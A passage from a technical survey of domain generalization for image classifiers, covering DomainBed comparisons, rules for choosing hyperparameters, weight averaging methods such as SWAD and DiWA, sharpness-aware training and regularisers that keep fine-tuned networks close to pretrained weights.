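Sener and Koltun also say that the constraint is unsuitable when performing well on the sources conflicts with performing well on the target. SDG can therefore help when a task is underspecified. In Colored MNIST, however, ignoring colour would lower source accuracy, which the constraint does not allow, so adding SDG to V-REx raised average accuracy only from 51.8% to 52.7%.

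## Do the methods beat plain training when all are tuned in the same way?

A new method can look better than plain training because its inventors tuned it more carefully, used a larger network or copied a weak baseline from an older paper. To remove these differences, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, software that gives every method the same networks, images and amount of tuning.

### The same budget for every method

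The first version of DomainBed compared plain training with eight rivals on seven datasets. These were the five standard collections, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST. For each method and target domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz followed the same steps:

1. They set aside a fifth of each domain's images for choosing settings.
2. They drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of the penalty, and trained a network with each.
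3. They picked one combination by a fixed selection rule and measured its accuracy on the target.
4. They repeated everything three times with new settings, new starting weights and new splits of the images, to see how much depended on a lucky search.

This required training 45,900 networks. The version published in 2021 compares thirteen methods with plain training, using 58,000 networks, and its figures differ slightly. The table gives average target accuracy over the seven datasets under pooled source validation, which picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the source domains.

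| Method | First version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 66.6% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| Self-challenging | not tested | 66.1% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 65.4% |
| V-REx | not tested | 65.6% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 64.8% |

No other method beat plain training by as much as one point, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement. Plain training's average changed by 0.4 points between the two versions, which is twice CORAL's lead in the first version.

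These results did not match those in earlier papers. Self-challenging, which hides a network's most predictive features during training, had scored 87.8% on PACS in the paper that introduced it. In DomainBed it scored 85.2%, and plain training scored 85.5%.

Plain training did well partly because DomainBed uses ResNet-50, a larger network than the ResNet-18 used in many earlier papers. Over the five standard collections, the larger network raised plain training's average accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3%, far more than any rival method added. Data augmentation added less than one point on average with ResNet-50. It raised accuracy on TerraIncognita from 41.5% to 46.1% but lowered it by about a point on VLCS and on Office-Home. Both ResNets had already been pretrained on augmented images, so these figures probably understate the effect of augmentation.

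According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, a claim that no method beats plain training can only hold for particular networks, datasets and search ranges, and a rival might do better with a stronger implementation. They also note that most of the rivals can behave like plain training, because the search can set the penalty close to zero. This narrows the differences between scores. If a strong penalty lowers source accuracy, pooled validation will tend to pick a weak one, which makes the rival nearly the same as plain training.

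### What the averages hide

The two digit datasets shrink the average differences between methods. With pooled validation, every method scored about 98% on Rotated MNIST, and all but one scored about 52% on Colored MNIST. Excluding these datasets raises CORAL's average lead over plain training in the published version from 0.9 points to 1.3. CORAL probably does help a little on Office-Home, where it beat plain training by 1.1 to 2.8 points in both versions and under all three of DomainBed's selection rules.

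A poor result on one dataset can also greatly lower a method's average. About three-quarters of group DRO's shortfall against plain training in the first version comes from DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and plain training 41.2%. On VLCS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, the two were within a percentage point of each other.

The largest difference that pooled validation hides is on Colored MNIST. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on the target (oracle selection), IRM reached 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. The published figures are 67.7% and 57.8%. The search therefore produced IRM networks that relied less on colour, but pooled validation did not select them, and IRM did no better than plain training as a result.

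IRM's advantage did not carry over to other datasets. Even with oracle selection, it scored 36.0% on DomainNet, compared with 41.6% for plain training.

### Three ways to choose the settings

A developer who adds a penalty has to decide how strong to make it, and has no target images to help. DomainBed compares two rules that use only source images with one that uses the target:

- *Pooled source validation* works if the target resembles the sources. It needs one network per combination of settings.
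- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains on all the source domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source domain. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all the sources. This works if the target differs from the sources in the way that they differ from one another.
- *Oracle selection* uses labelled target images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard it as a valid way to compare methods, but it gives a rough idea of how much a better rule could gain. They limited it to the final network from each of the 20 combinations, with no early stopping.

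The table gives the accuracy of plain training under each rule in the first version.

| Dataset | Pooled | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
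| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

Pooled validation is 3.2 points better than leave-one-domain-out on average across all seven datasets, but only 0.8 points better when Colored MNIST is excluded.

Leave-one-domain-out validation works unusually badly on Colored MNIST. DomainBed uses each of the dataset's three domains as the target in turn, and colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in them. When the 90% domain is the target, colour matches the label 45% of the time in the two sources combined and shape matches it 75% of the time, so plain training should learn shape and do well. But with only two sources, leave-one-domain-out validation trains each trial network on one source and tests it on the other. Colour predicts the label better than shape in each source, but in opposite directions, so the trial networks score about 10% and 20%. Settings so poor that a network learns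 nothing score 50%, so the validation selects those instead.

The published score for leave-one-domain-out validation is 36.7%. A classifier would get the same average by guessing on two of the targets (50% each) and following colour on the third (10%). The problem should shrink with more source domains, because the networks trained for validation would then see almost the same mix of domains as the final network.

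The published version's results are less favourable to leave-one-domain-out validation on real images. On TerraIncognita, plain training scored 4.7 points lower with it than with pooled validation, and 10 of the 13 rival methods also did worse. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results show that the other three did better: Group DRO, mixup and a method that matches feature distributions.

The published results also contain an exception to the claim that no rival method beats plain training by more than one percentage point under any selection rule. With leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL averaged 65.0% and plain training 63.2%.

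In the first version, plain training's accuracy on TerraIncognita was 5.5 points higher with oracle selection than with pooled validation. No other method beat plain training by nearly that much there under pooled validation, so a better way to choose settings could raise accuracy more than a better penalty.

Some researchers still report oracle results. *PEER pressure* (2025), which proposes a regularisation method for training on a single source domain, tuned its settings on the target, although its method also beat the baselines when tuned on source images or altered copies of them. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that, under oracle selection, Fishr and a related method beat plain training on the harder datasets. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the difference between oracle and pooled results to measure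 leaked target information. That difference shrank when several domains served as targets together, presumably because one combination of settings then had to suit them all.

### One setting and no training noise

Li and colleagues suspected that 20 random combinations and three repeats were too few to tune a deep network reliably. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that trying more than 20 combinations did not significantly improve their results, but a larger search doesn't remove the noise in each network's validation score. Li and colleagues avoided that noise by comparing the two source-based rules on their linear classifiers.

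The last column of the table shows how many times stronger the regularisation chosen by leave-one-domain-out validation typically was.

| Dataset | Leave-one-domain-out | Pooled | Times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 45.4% | 38.8% | 250 |
| SVIRO | 97.2% | 95.3% | 100 |
| PACS | 74.3% | 70.6% | 27 |
| Rotated MNIST | 71.6% | 71.2% | 6 |
| Office-Home | 73.6% | 73.1% | 3 |
| VLCS | 80.4% | 80.5% | 1.2 |

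Leaving domains out helped most where it led to much stronger regularisation. On VLCS, both rules gave nearly the same strength, so accuracy hardly differed. The pattern was similar with features from a smaller pretrained network, where accuracy on TerraIncognita was 37.1% against 33.1%.

Li and colleagues' result, which they call decisive, is strong evidence for a linear classifier with one setting to tune. But a developer who fine-tunes a whole network also has to choose a learning rate, a batch size and often several penalties. Those choices interact, and the best combination for a network trained on two domains may not be the best for one trained on three.

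### Adding domain differences to the selection rule

A selection rule can also take account of how much a network's features differ between source domains. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, proved that, for a fixed last layer, demanding a lower source loss can never reduce the smallest achievable difference between source and target, and may increase it. They therefore proposed choosing the network with the lowest value of

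0.8 × (source validation loss) + 0.2 × (difference between the source domains' features)

They considered only networks whose source loss ranked between the best 5% and the median, which excludes both extreme fits and poor ones.

Tests of the rule covered 12 DomainBed methods but not plain training. The rule beat pooled validation for 7 of them on PACS, 8 on VLCS and 9 on the hardest domain of Colored MNIST. These counts overstate its benefit. Average accuracy over the 12 methods fell from 84.4% to 84.0% on PACS and rose from 78.0% to 78.5% on VLCS. On Colored MNIST it rose from 10.2% to 11.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

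### A rule fixed in advance

Researchers who try many selection rules on the same benchmarks and keep the best one have used the target domains indirectly, even if each rule uses only source images. Zaveri (2026) guarded against this in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* by designing a rule on two datasets and testing it on two others.

Zaveri drew 64 combinations of six settings, including learning rate, weight decay and dropout, and used the same 64 for every target. On VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 and used the results to design this rule:

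1. Keep the 16 combinations with the best pooled source validation scores.
2. For each of these, leave out each source domain in turn and record the accuracy on it.
3. Choose the combination with the highest mean accuracy minus standard deviation.

The last step favours consistency. A combination that scores 60% on each of the three domains left out gets 60. One that scores 80%, 70% and 45% has a higher mean, 65%, but subtracting its standard deviation of 14.7 points leaves it with only 50.3.

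Zaveri then finalised the rule before training any models on TerraIncognita or SVIRO, and compared the combinations chosen by the rule with those chosen by pooled validation. Zaveri did five training runs with each chosen combination and measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset | Targets | Average change | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 4 | +0.444 points | 2 | 2 |
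| SVIRO | 10 | −0.251 points | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | 14 | +0.097 points | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined change runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points. The sign of the change depends on how the targets are weighted, since counting all 14 equally would give about −0.05 points. Changes for individual targets range from a loss of 4.3 points for one car model to a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location.

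For all 14 targets, the rule selected a combination with a better consistency score on the sources than the one selected by pooled validation, but only five of these combinations did better on the target. Doing well on every source domain was therefore a poor guide to which of several good combinations would work best on a new domain.

This does not show that the two rules are equally good, because the interval runs from a loss of more than half a point to a gain of nearly a point. Zaveri also used a ResNet-18 with most of its layers frozen and only 200 training steps, so training a whole network for longer could give a different result. Training noise was large too, with a typical standard deviation of 2.3 points across repeated runs with the same settings on TerraIncognita.

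The study also does not contradict the result for linear classifiers. Its rule first discards 48 of the 64 combinations by pooled validation, which may remove the strongly regularised ones that leaving domains out would have chosen. Zaveri tested leave-one-domain-out validation without this filter on VLCS and Office-Home. The combination with the best mean score was 2.1 points below the best of the 64 on the target, while the one chosen by pooled validation was 0.9 points below. However, Li and colleagues also found little or no benefit from leaving domains out on these datasets.

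A developer tuning one penalty on fixed features therefore has good reason to leave domains out for validation. For a deep network with many settings, pooled validation takes less compute, and these experiments give no reliable reason to replace it.

### Comparisons since DomainBed

Copied baseline scores can still make a method look like an improvement. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) takes most of its comparison scores from earlier papers. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published scores beside its own reruns, which shows how misleading copied scores can be. One of the methods it lists is IB-ERM, which penalises the information that a network's features carry. The table gives accuracy on TerraIncognita.

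| Method | Published score | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 46.1% | 49.0% |
| IB-ERM | 56.4% | 50.3% |

The gain was 10.3 points in the published scores but 1.3 in the reruns. On Office-Home, IB-ERM scored 65.6% in the reruns, lower than the 67.1% for plain training.

Keeping the settings fixed across datasets also limits the effects of tuning. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) chose the strengths of its two penalties by validation accuracy on PACS and used them on every dataset. It reports that its method remained competitive with the strongest rivals, though tuning for each dataset might have improved its results slightly on VLCS and TerraIncognita.

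The baseline has also improved. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a better-tuned form of plain training, beat all recent methods on DomainBed. According to *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), ERM++ trains the last layer before the rest, controls the fine-tuning and averages the network's weights. It therefore includes regularisation of its own, so the result is not evidence against regularisation, but it does suggest that these general techniques can work better than many methods designed for domain generalization.

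In the largest recent comparison, which involves several kinds of signal at once, Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks to compare plain training with eight specialised methods on six datasets. They tried each method's default settings and 10 random combinations, chose among these by pooled source validation, and retrained with the selected settings twice more. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains after training on several sources.

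| Task | Signals | Plain training | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | video, sound | 59.8% | 64.9% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters | video, sound | 68.9% | 71.0% |
| Faults in motors | vibration, sound | 69.9% | 78.2% |
| Sentiment of speakers | video, sound, text | 65.6% | 66.6% |

The best specialised methods gain 5 points on kitchen videos and 8 points on motor faults, which is more than marginal, contrary to what Dong and colleagues conclude. However, the best method differs between tasks, and picking it after seeing the target scores makes the specialised methods look better than they are. The method that did best on the kitchen videos in the table came last on motor faults, below plain training.

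With several source domains, three of the eight rival methods still beat plain training in all ten combinations of dataset and signals. One of them, MOOSA, gained 1.0 to 8.3 points. It gives the network extra tasks, such as reconstructing one signal from another and solving jigsaw puzzles made from several signals.

None of the tasks uses still images alone, so the comparison is weak evidence of how large the gains would be for an image classifier. Reconstructing sound from video, for example, has no counterpart when the only input is a photograph. A method's rank on one task is a poor guide to its rank on another, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to image classifiers.

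The choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice of method on one of these datasets. CLIP, with no training on the source domains, recognised 91.1% of the actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, 20 percentage points more than the best specialised method using video and sound. On the kitchen videos, its accuracy was 33.0%, far below that of plain training.

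## Does averaging model weights help on unseen domains?

ERM++ averages model weights, as do many of the highest-scoring methods on the standard benchmarks. The usual argument for averaging is that it finds flat minima, regions where the loss stays low when the weights change a little.

### Flat and sharp minima

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its source loss is the lower of two curves, 0.1 + 10(*w* − 1)² and 0.1 + 0.5(*w* − 4)². The loss has a sharp minimum at *w* = 1 and a flat one at *w* = 4. Both minima have a loss of 0.1, so the source loss gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose also that in a new domain the whole loss curve moves to the right, while *w* stays at its trained value.

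| Distance the curve moves | Loss at the sharp minimum | Loss at the flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 1.70 | 0.18 |

Every set of images has its own loss curve, so domain shift can be modelled as a change in that curve. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) expect the curve to change more between domains than between training and test images from one domain, so flatness should matter more for new domains.

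The sketch assumes that the target's loss curve has the same shape as the source's and is shifted only slightly. This assumption fails on Colored MNIST, because classifying by colour gives a much higher loss in the target than in the source, no matter how flat the source loss is around that solution.

Flatness also depends on how the weights are scaled. A tiny network that computes *b* × max(0, *ax*) makes the same predictions with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 as with *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1. But adding 0.1 to *b* raises the output by 10% in the first case and doubles it in the second, so the second minimum is much sharper in that direction. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this kind of rescaling to make a network's minimum arbitrarily sharper without changing its predictions. Flatness in this simple sense therefore can't determine how well a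 network does on new images.

Later work found exceptions to the link between flatness and generalisation. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) showed that, for some two-layer networks, even the flattest solutions can fail on new data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

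### How SWAD chooses what to average

Suppose training bounces around the flat valley and visits *w* = 3.2, 4.9, 3.8 and 4.1. The average loss at these points is 0.29, but the average of the points is *w* = 4.0, at the bottom of the valley, where the loss is 0.10. Stochastic weight averaging, an earlier method, uses this effect by averaging sets of weights from late in training, usually fewer than ten.

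Cha and colleagues changed which weights go into the average. Their method, stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD), works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the network in the ordinary way and regularly measure its loss on held-out source images.
2. Start averaging when a measurement is no higher than the two after it, which suggests that the loss has stopped falling.
3. Stop when six measurements in a row are more than 30% above the loss at the start (20% for VLCS), which suggests overfitting.
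4. Average the weights from every training step in between, and use the result as the final network.

For example, if the validation loss is 0.20 at the start, averaging ends once six measurements in a row exceed 0.26. The method needs no domain labels, and the final network is no slower than an ordinary one.

Cha and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the target loss. It is the sum of the highest source loss within a fixed distance of the network's weights, the average difference between the source and target image distributions, and an allowance for sampling error. The first term is smaller when the weights lie in a flat region of the source loss.

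The proof assumes that the same rule labels images in every domain. Even then, the bound is uninformative for a change from photographs to sketches. No image could belong to both domains, so the second term alone is 1, the highest loss that the proof allows. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* adds that flatness lowers the bound by the same amount whether or not the domain changes, so the bound doesn't explain why flatness would help with domain shift in particular.

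The experimental evidence for weight averaging is stronger than the theory behind it. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the target domains. For plain training, it includes both the published scores and those from Cha and colleagues' own runs.

| Dataset | Plain training, published | Plain training, rerun | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
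| Office-Home | 66.5% | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 44.0% | 46.5% |
| Average | 63.3% | 64.2% | 66.9% |

Cha and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points for SWAD, but the fairer comparison, with their own baseline runs, gives 2.7. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from DomainNet, where they trained for three times as many steps as the earlier benchmark did. The 2.7-point gain is still larger than that of any penalty based on domain labels in the same comparison. Adding CORAL, the best of those penalties, to SWAD raised the average accuracy only to 67.3%.

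In a separate test on PACS and VLCS, SWAD averaged 83.0%. Using weights from every hundredth step instead of every step lowered this to 82.2%, and averaging over the last 1,000 steps instead of the chosen interval lowered it to 81.7%.

### Averaging more of a run, or more runs

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, found that choosing the interval carefully is mostly unnecessary. They start averaging soon after fine-tuning begins and continue to the end. If the average already covers *k* steps, the next one is

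new average = (*k* × old average + current weights)/(*k* + 1)

They also measured validation accuracy with the averaged network instead of the current one. This simple average scored 66.5%, close to SWAD, without SWAD's three extra settings. They then built an ensemble of these averaged networks, which averages their predictions instead of their weights. The ensemble scored higher, but every network in it has to process every image.

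*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* introduces DiWA, which avoids this drawback by averaging the weights of networks from separate training runs. Averaging weights can fail badly. For example, averaging the two minima of the one-weight network gives *w* = 2.5, where the loss is about 1.2. DiWA therefore starts every run from the same pretrained network and the same last layer, and varies settings such as the learning rate only moderately. In practice, this keeps the runs close enough to average.

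| Method | Runs combined | Networks used per image | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 1 | 64.0% |
| Simple average | 1 | 1 | 66.5% |
| SWAD | 1 | 1 | 66.9% |
| Ensemble | 6 | 6 | 66.8% |
| Ensemble of simple averages | 6 | 6 | 68.0% |
| DiWA | 60 | 1 | 68.0% |

Part of DiWA's lead comes from training the last layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. With the same start, plain training reached 65.6% accuracy, and averaging weights from a single run reached 67.1%. Averaging across 20 runs raised this to 67.6%, and across 60 runs to 68.0%. The 20-run version takes little extra compute for a developer who already trains 20 networks to choose settings.

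A simple average does about as well on the same five datasets as DSP-Reg, the penalty from January 2026.

### Seeking flat minima directly

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flat regions during training. It minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights θ:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of *L*(θ + ε)

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then updates the weights to lower the loss at that point.

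With ρ = 0.2, the highest nearby loss in the one-weight example is 0.50 at the sharp minimum and 0.12 at the flat one, so SAM favours the flat one. But if the loss at the flat minimum were 0.6, the highest nearby loss would be 0.62, and SAM would favour the sharp one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, regard this as a flaw. They focus on the gap *h* between the highest nearby loss and the loss at θ itself, because 2*h*/ρ² approximates the steepest curvature at a minimum. The gap is 0.40 in the sharp valley and 0.02 in the flat one, which gives curvatures of 20 and 1. Their method, SAGM, approximately minimises

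*L*(θ) + *L*ₚ(θ) − α ∇*L*(θ) · ∇*L*ₚ(θ)

where *L*ₚ is SAM's estimate of the highest nearby loss and α is a constant. The last term rewards weights at which both losses fall in the same direction, so that lowering them also tends to narrow the gap. SAGM costs about as much as SAM, and Wang and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods on all five standard datasets.

However, the sharp valley that SAM selects can sometimes be the better choice. If the loss curve moved by 0.2, the loss would be 0.50 in the sharp valley and 0.62 in the flat one. The flat valley would be better only after a larger move, and a developer doesn't know in advance how far the curve will move.

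SAM helps little on new domains. In experiments by Cha and colleagues, it averaged 64.5%, 0.3 points more than their own runs of plain training, but on TerraIncognita it scored 43.3%, 4.5 points less than plain training. Cho and colleagues report better results than SAM on the five datasets with GENIE, an optimiser whose main aim is to balance how much each parameter's updates contribute to lowering the loss on new data, rather than to seek flatness. It does this so that a few parameters don't dominate training.

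### Why does averaging help?

Flatness alone does not seem to explain why averaging helps. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* compared SAM with simple averaging on Office-Home, with art as the target. SAM found minima at least as flat as those of the average, but its target accuracy was lower. Combining the two gave even flatter minima but did not improve on the average alone. Cha and colleagues had already found that adding SAM to SWAD lowered its average accuracy from 66.9% to 65.5%.

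Another explanation is that averaging cancels out errors that vary from one network to another. For *M* networks and squared error, the DiWA analysis gives

expected target error ≈ bias² + *V*/*M* + (1 − 1/*M*)*C*

The bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of all possible training runs. *V* is the variance of a single network's predictions between runs, and *C* is the covariance between two networks' predictions, which is high when they make the same mistakes. If *V* is 0.12 and *C* is 0.03, combining 20 networks reduces the sum of the last two terms from 0.12 to about 0.035. If *C* is instead 0.09, as it might be for networks from a single run, the sum falls only to about 0.09.

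This formula applies to averaged predictions. It also approximately applies to averaged weights when the networks' weights are close together, because the effects of small differences from the average on the predictions mostly cancel.

Several results support this explanation. An ordinary ensemble gained about as much as a simple weight average, although it never averages weights and so doesn't need a flat region between networks. On Office-Home, averaging helped more when the networks made different mistakes, and networks from separate runs made more varied mistakes than networks from one run. Networks from a single SAM run were less varied than those from an ordinary run, which could explain why SAM and averaging combine poorly.

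Averaging should not help when every network makes the same mistake. On Colored MNIST, when the target was the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed and settings were chosen by target accuracy, plain training scored 21.5%, a simple average 10.2% and DiWA 10.6%. An ensemble scored 9.9%, so the failure isn't specific to averaging weights. IRM, which penalises the colour rule, scored 58.5%. These results fit the variance explanation but don't refute the flatness explanation, because the bound of Cha and colleagues assumes that the labelling rule stays the same.

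Averaging also makes it easier to decide when to stop training. Without it, target accuracy can swing widely during a run while source accuracy barely changes. Arpit and colleagues measured the rank correlation between source validation accuracy and target accuracy during training on TerraIncognita. A correlation of 1 would mean that source validation accuracy ranks every checkpoint in the correct order.

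| Target camera | Ordinary network | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

Choosing a better time to stop training probably doesn't mainly explain the gain in accuracy. Ensembles of ordinary networks also had low rank correlations on three of the four cameras, between 0.08 and 0.48, yet they were about as accurate as simple averages of weights across the five datasets. Steadier accuracy during training may itself result from lower variance. The correlation between separately trained networks remained poor, so averaging doesn't solve the problem of choosing settings.

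Much of the benefit of averaging also appears on domains seen in training. When Arpit and colleagues trained and tested on all four domains of Office-Home, averaging raised accuracy from 77.1% to 83.6%, compared with a rise from 66.6% to 70.6% on unseen domains. Averaging may therefore help mostly by making the network better at the task in general, with little effect on its use of domain-specific cues.

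### How much remains after better tuning?

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) added improvements to plain training one at a time, including a simple average of the weights. The table gives average target accuracy on the five datasets.

| Training procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 63.7% |
| + simple average of weights | 66.0% |
| + retraining with the validation images included | 66.5% |
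| + training the last layer first | 67.3% |
| + choosing the length of training automatically | 67.6% |
| + better pretrained weights | 68.9% |

Averaging model weights contributed 2.3 points of the 5.2-point gain, more than any other change. It still helped when combined with the other improvements: removing it from the full procedure lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 65.9%. (The printed PACS score for that test, 72.3%, doesn't match the average and is probably a misprint for 82.3%.) On VLCS, however, accuracy was 1.8 points higher without averaging.

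More elaborate forms of averaging add little to ERM++. SWAD needs validation images to choose which training steps to average over, so Teterwak and colleagues tested it without ERM++'s retraining step, which trains on those images. In that test, SWAD raised accuracy from 67.7% to 68.0%. Adding DiWA to the full ERM++ procedure raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. Teterwak and colleagues estimate that the original version of DiWA needs about 15 times as much training compute as a shorter version of ERM++ that scored 68.4%.

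Averaging more varied networks doesn't always work better than averaging the weights from a single run. On DomainNet, Teterwak and colleagues trained a general network, fine-tuned a separate copy on each source domain and averaged the copies. The result scored 46.1%, above the 44.1% from plain training but below the 48.0% from a simple average of one run on all the sources.

ERM++ uses a ResNet-50 without weight decay or dropout, so a strong baseline doesn't need every common regulariser. But the choice of pretrained weights can matter more than averaging. Across four sets of pretrained weights for the same network, average target accuracy ranged from 62.3% to 68.4%. The set with the lowest target accuracy was more accurate on ImageNet than the set with the highest, so a developer could not have chosen the weights well by ImageNet accuracy. Teterwak and colleagues picked the best set after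 seeing target scores, which probably makes the last step in the table look somewhat better than it would be in practice.

Averaging also seems to help more with stronger pretraining. Arpit and colleagues found that a simple average gained 2.5 points with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, 3.9 points with a network of similar size pretrained on about a billion images, and 5.0 points with a larger network pretrained on 3.6 billion images. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested methods on images that CLIP had not already matched well to their labels. Averaging combined with a penalty that keeps features close to the pretrained ones slightly beat a newer method on these images, but every method did poorly.

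## Does keeping a pretrained model close to its starting point help?

A network pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images can be more accurate on an unseen domain before fine-tuning than after. One family of regularisers therefore keeps the network close to its pretrained weights, features or outputs during fine-tuning on the source domains. With CLIP, these methods do much better than fine-tuning with standard settings. Their advantage over fine-tuning with gentler settings is smaller, and much of their accuracy on the usual benchmarks comes from what CLIP learned about the target domains during pretraining.

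### How fine-tuning damages general features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning a whole network with training only its last layer on frozen features. They also tried LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), which trains the last layer first and then the whole network. The table gives average accuracy on six source datasets and on ten shifted test sets.

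| Method | Source | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small example shows how fine-tuning can do this damage. Suppose a pretrained feature for pointed ears equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, where *x*₁ measures ears in photographs and *x*₂ measures ears in drawings. The correct score for "cat" is 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂). The source domains contain only photographs, so *x*₂ is always zero in training. The new last layer's weight starts at zero.

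- *Training only the last layer* raises its weight to 2, which is right for both photographs and drawings.
- *Fine-tuning* changes the last layer and the feature together. No training image contains a drawn ear, so the feature's response to drawn ears stays the same. With very small steps, training ends with the feature 1.60*x*₁ + *x*₂ and a last-layer weight of 1.25. Photographs get the correct score, since 1.60 × 1.25 = 2, but drawings get 1.25*x*₂ instead of 2*x*₂.
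- *LP-FT* starts fine-tuning with a last-layer weight of 2. The training error is already zero, so the feature doesn't change.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the target data varies in directions absent from the training data, fine-tuning has a higher target error than training the last layer alone. This holds throughout fine-tuning, so early stopping can't prevent it. In their experiments, fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy on the shifted sets, compared with 67.1% for training the last layer alone, even when they chose the stopping time and learning rate for fine-tuning by accuracy on those sets.

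The evidence that real networks fail for this reason is weaker. On photographs of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of source images only about 13% further than those of target images, which is a small difference for a theory that depends on uneven change. LP-FT moved both by less than a tenth as much as fine-tuning. Ordinary overfitting also contributed to the average gap on shifted images. With DomainNet sketches as the training data, fine-tuning did worse than training only the last layer, even on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%). Excluding DomainNet reduces the average gap from 7 points to 5.

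On the rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which closely resemble the originals, fine-tuning did better than training only the last layer. It can also do better when the pretrained features are poor, because those features need to change.

Results with LP-FT are mixed for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Training the last layer first was one of the steps that improved ERM++. It also helped the method in *Open Domain Generalization with a Single Network by Regularization Exploiting Pre-trained Features* (Chung, Yoo and Kwak, 2023). On a harder version of Office-Home whose target contains unknown classes, that method scored 58.7% with this step and 53.8% without it. But *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that LP-FT averaged 63.3% on the five standard datasets, slightly below the 64.2% for plain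 training.

### Staying close in weights

Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, which can pull a pretrained network away from what it has learned. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed pulling the weights towards their starting values instead. Their method, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), minimises

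source loss + (α/2)‖*w* − *w*⁰‖² + (β/2)‖*v*‖²

where *w* holds the weights that existed before fine-tuning, *w*⁰ their pretrained values and *v* the weights of the new last layer. The new weights have no pretrained values, so they get ordinary weight decay.

Suppose a weight's pretrained value is 3 and the source loss is ½(*w* − 5)², which is lowest at *w* = 5. With a penalty strength of 1, L2-SP gives *w* = 4, halfway between the two. Weight decay of the same strength gives *w* = 2.5, which is further from 5 than the pretrained value was.

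Li and colleagues designed L2-SP for learning new tasks from few labelled images, not for unseen domains. Cha and colleagues tested it on the five standard datasets with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy averaged 63.6%, slightly below plain training.

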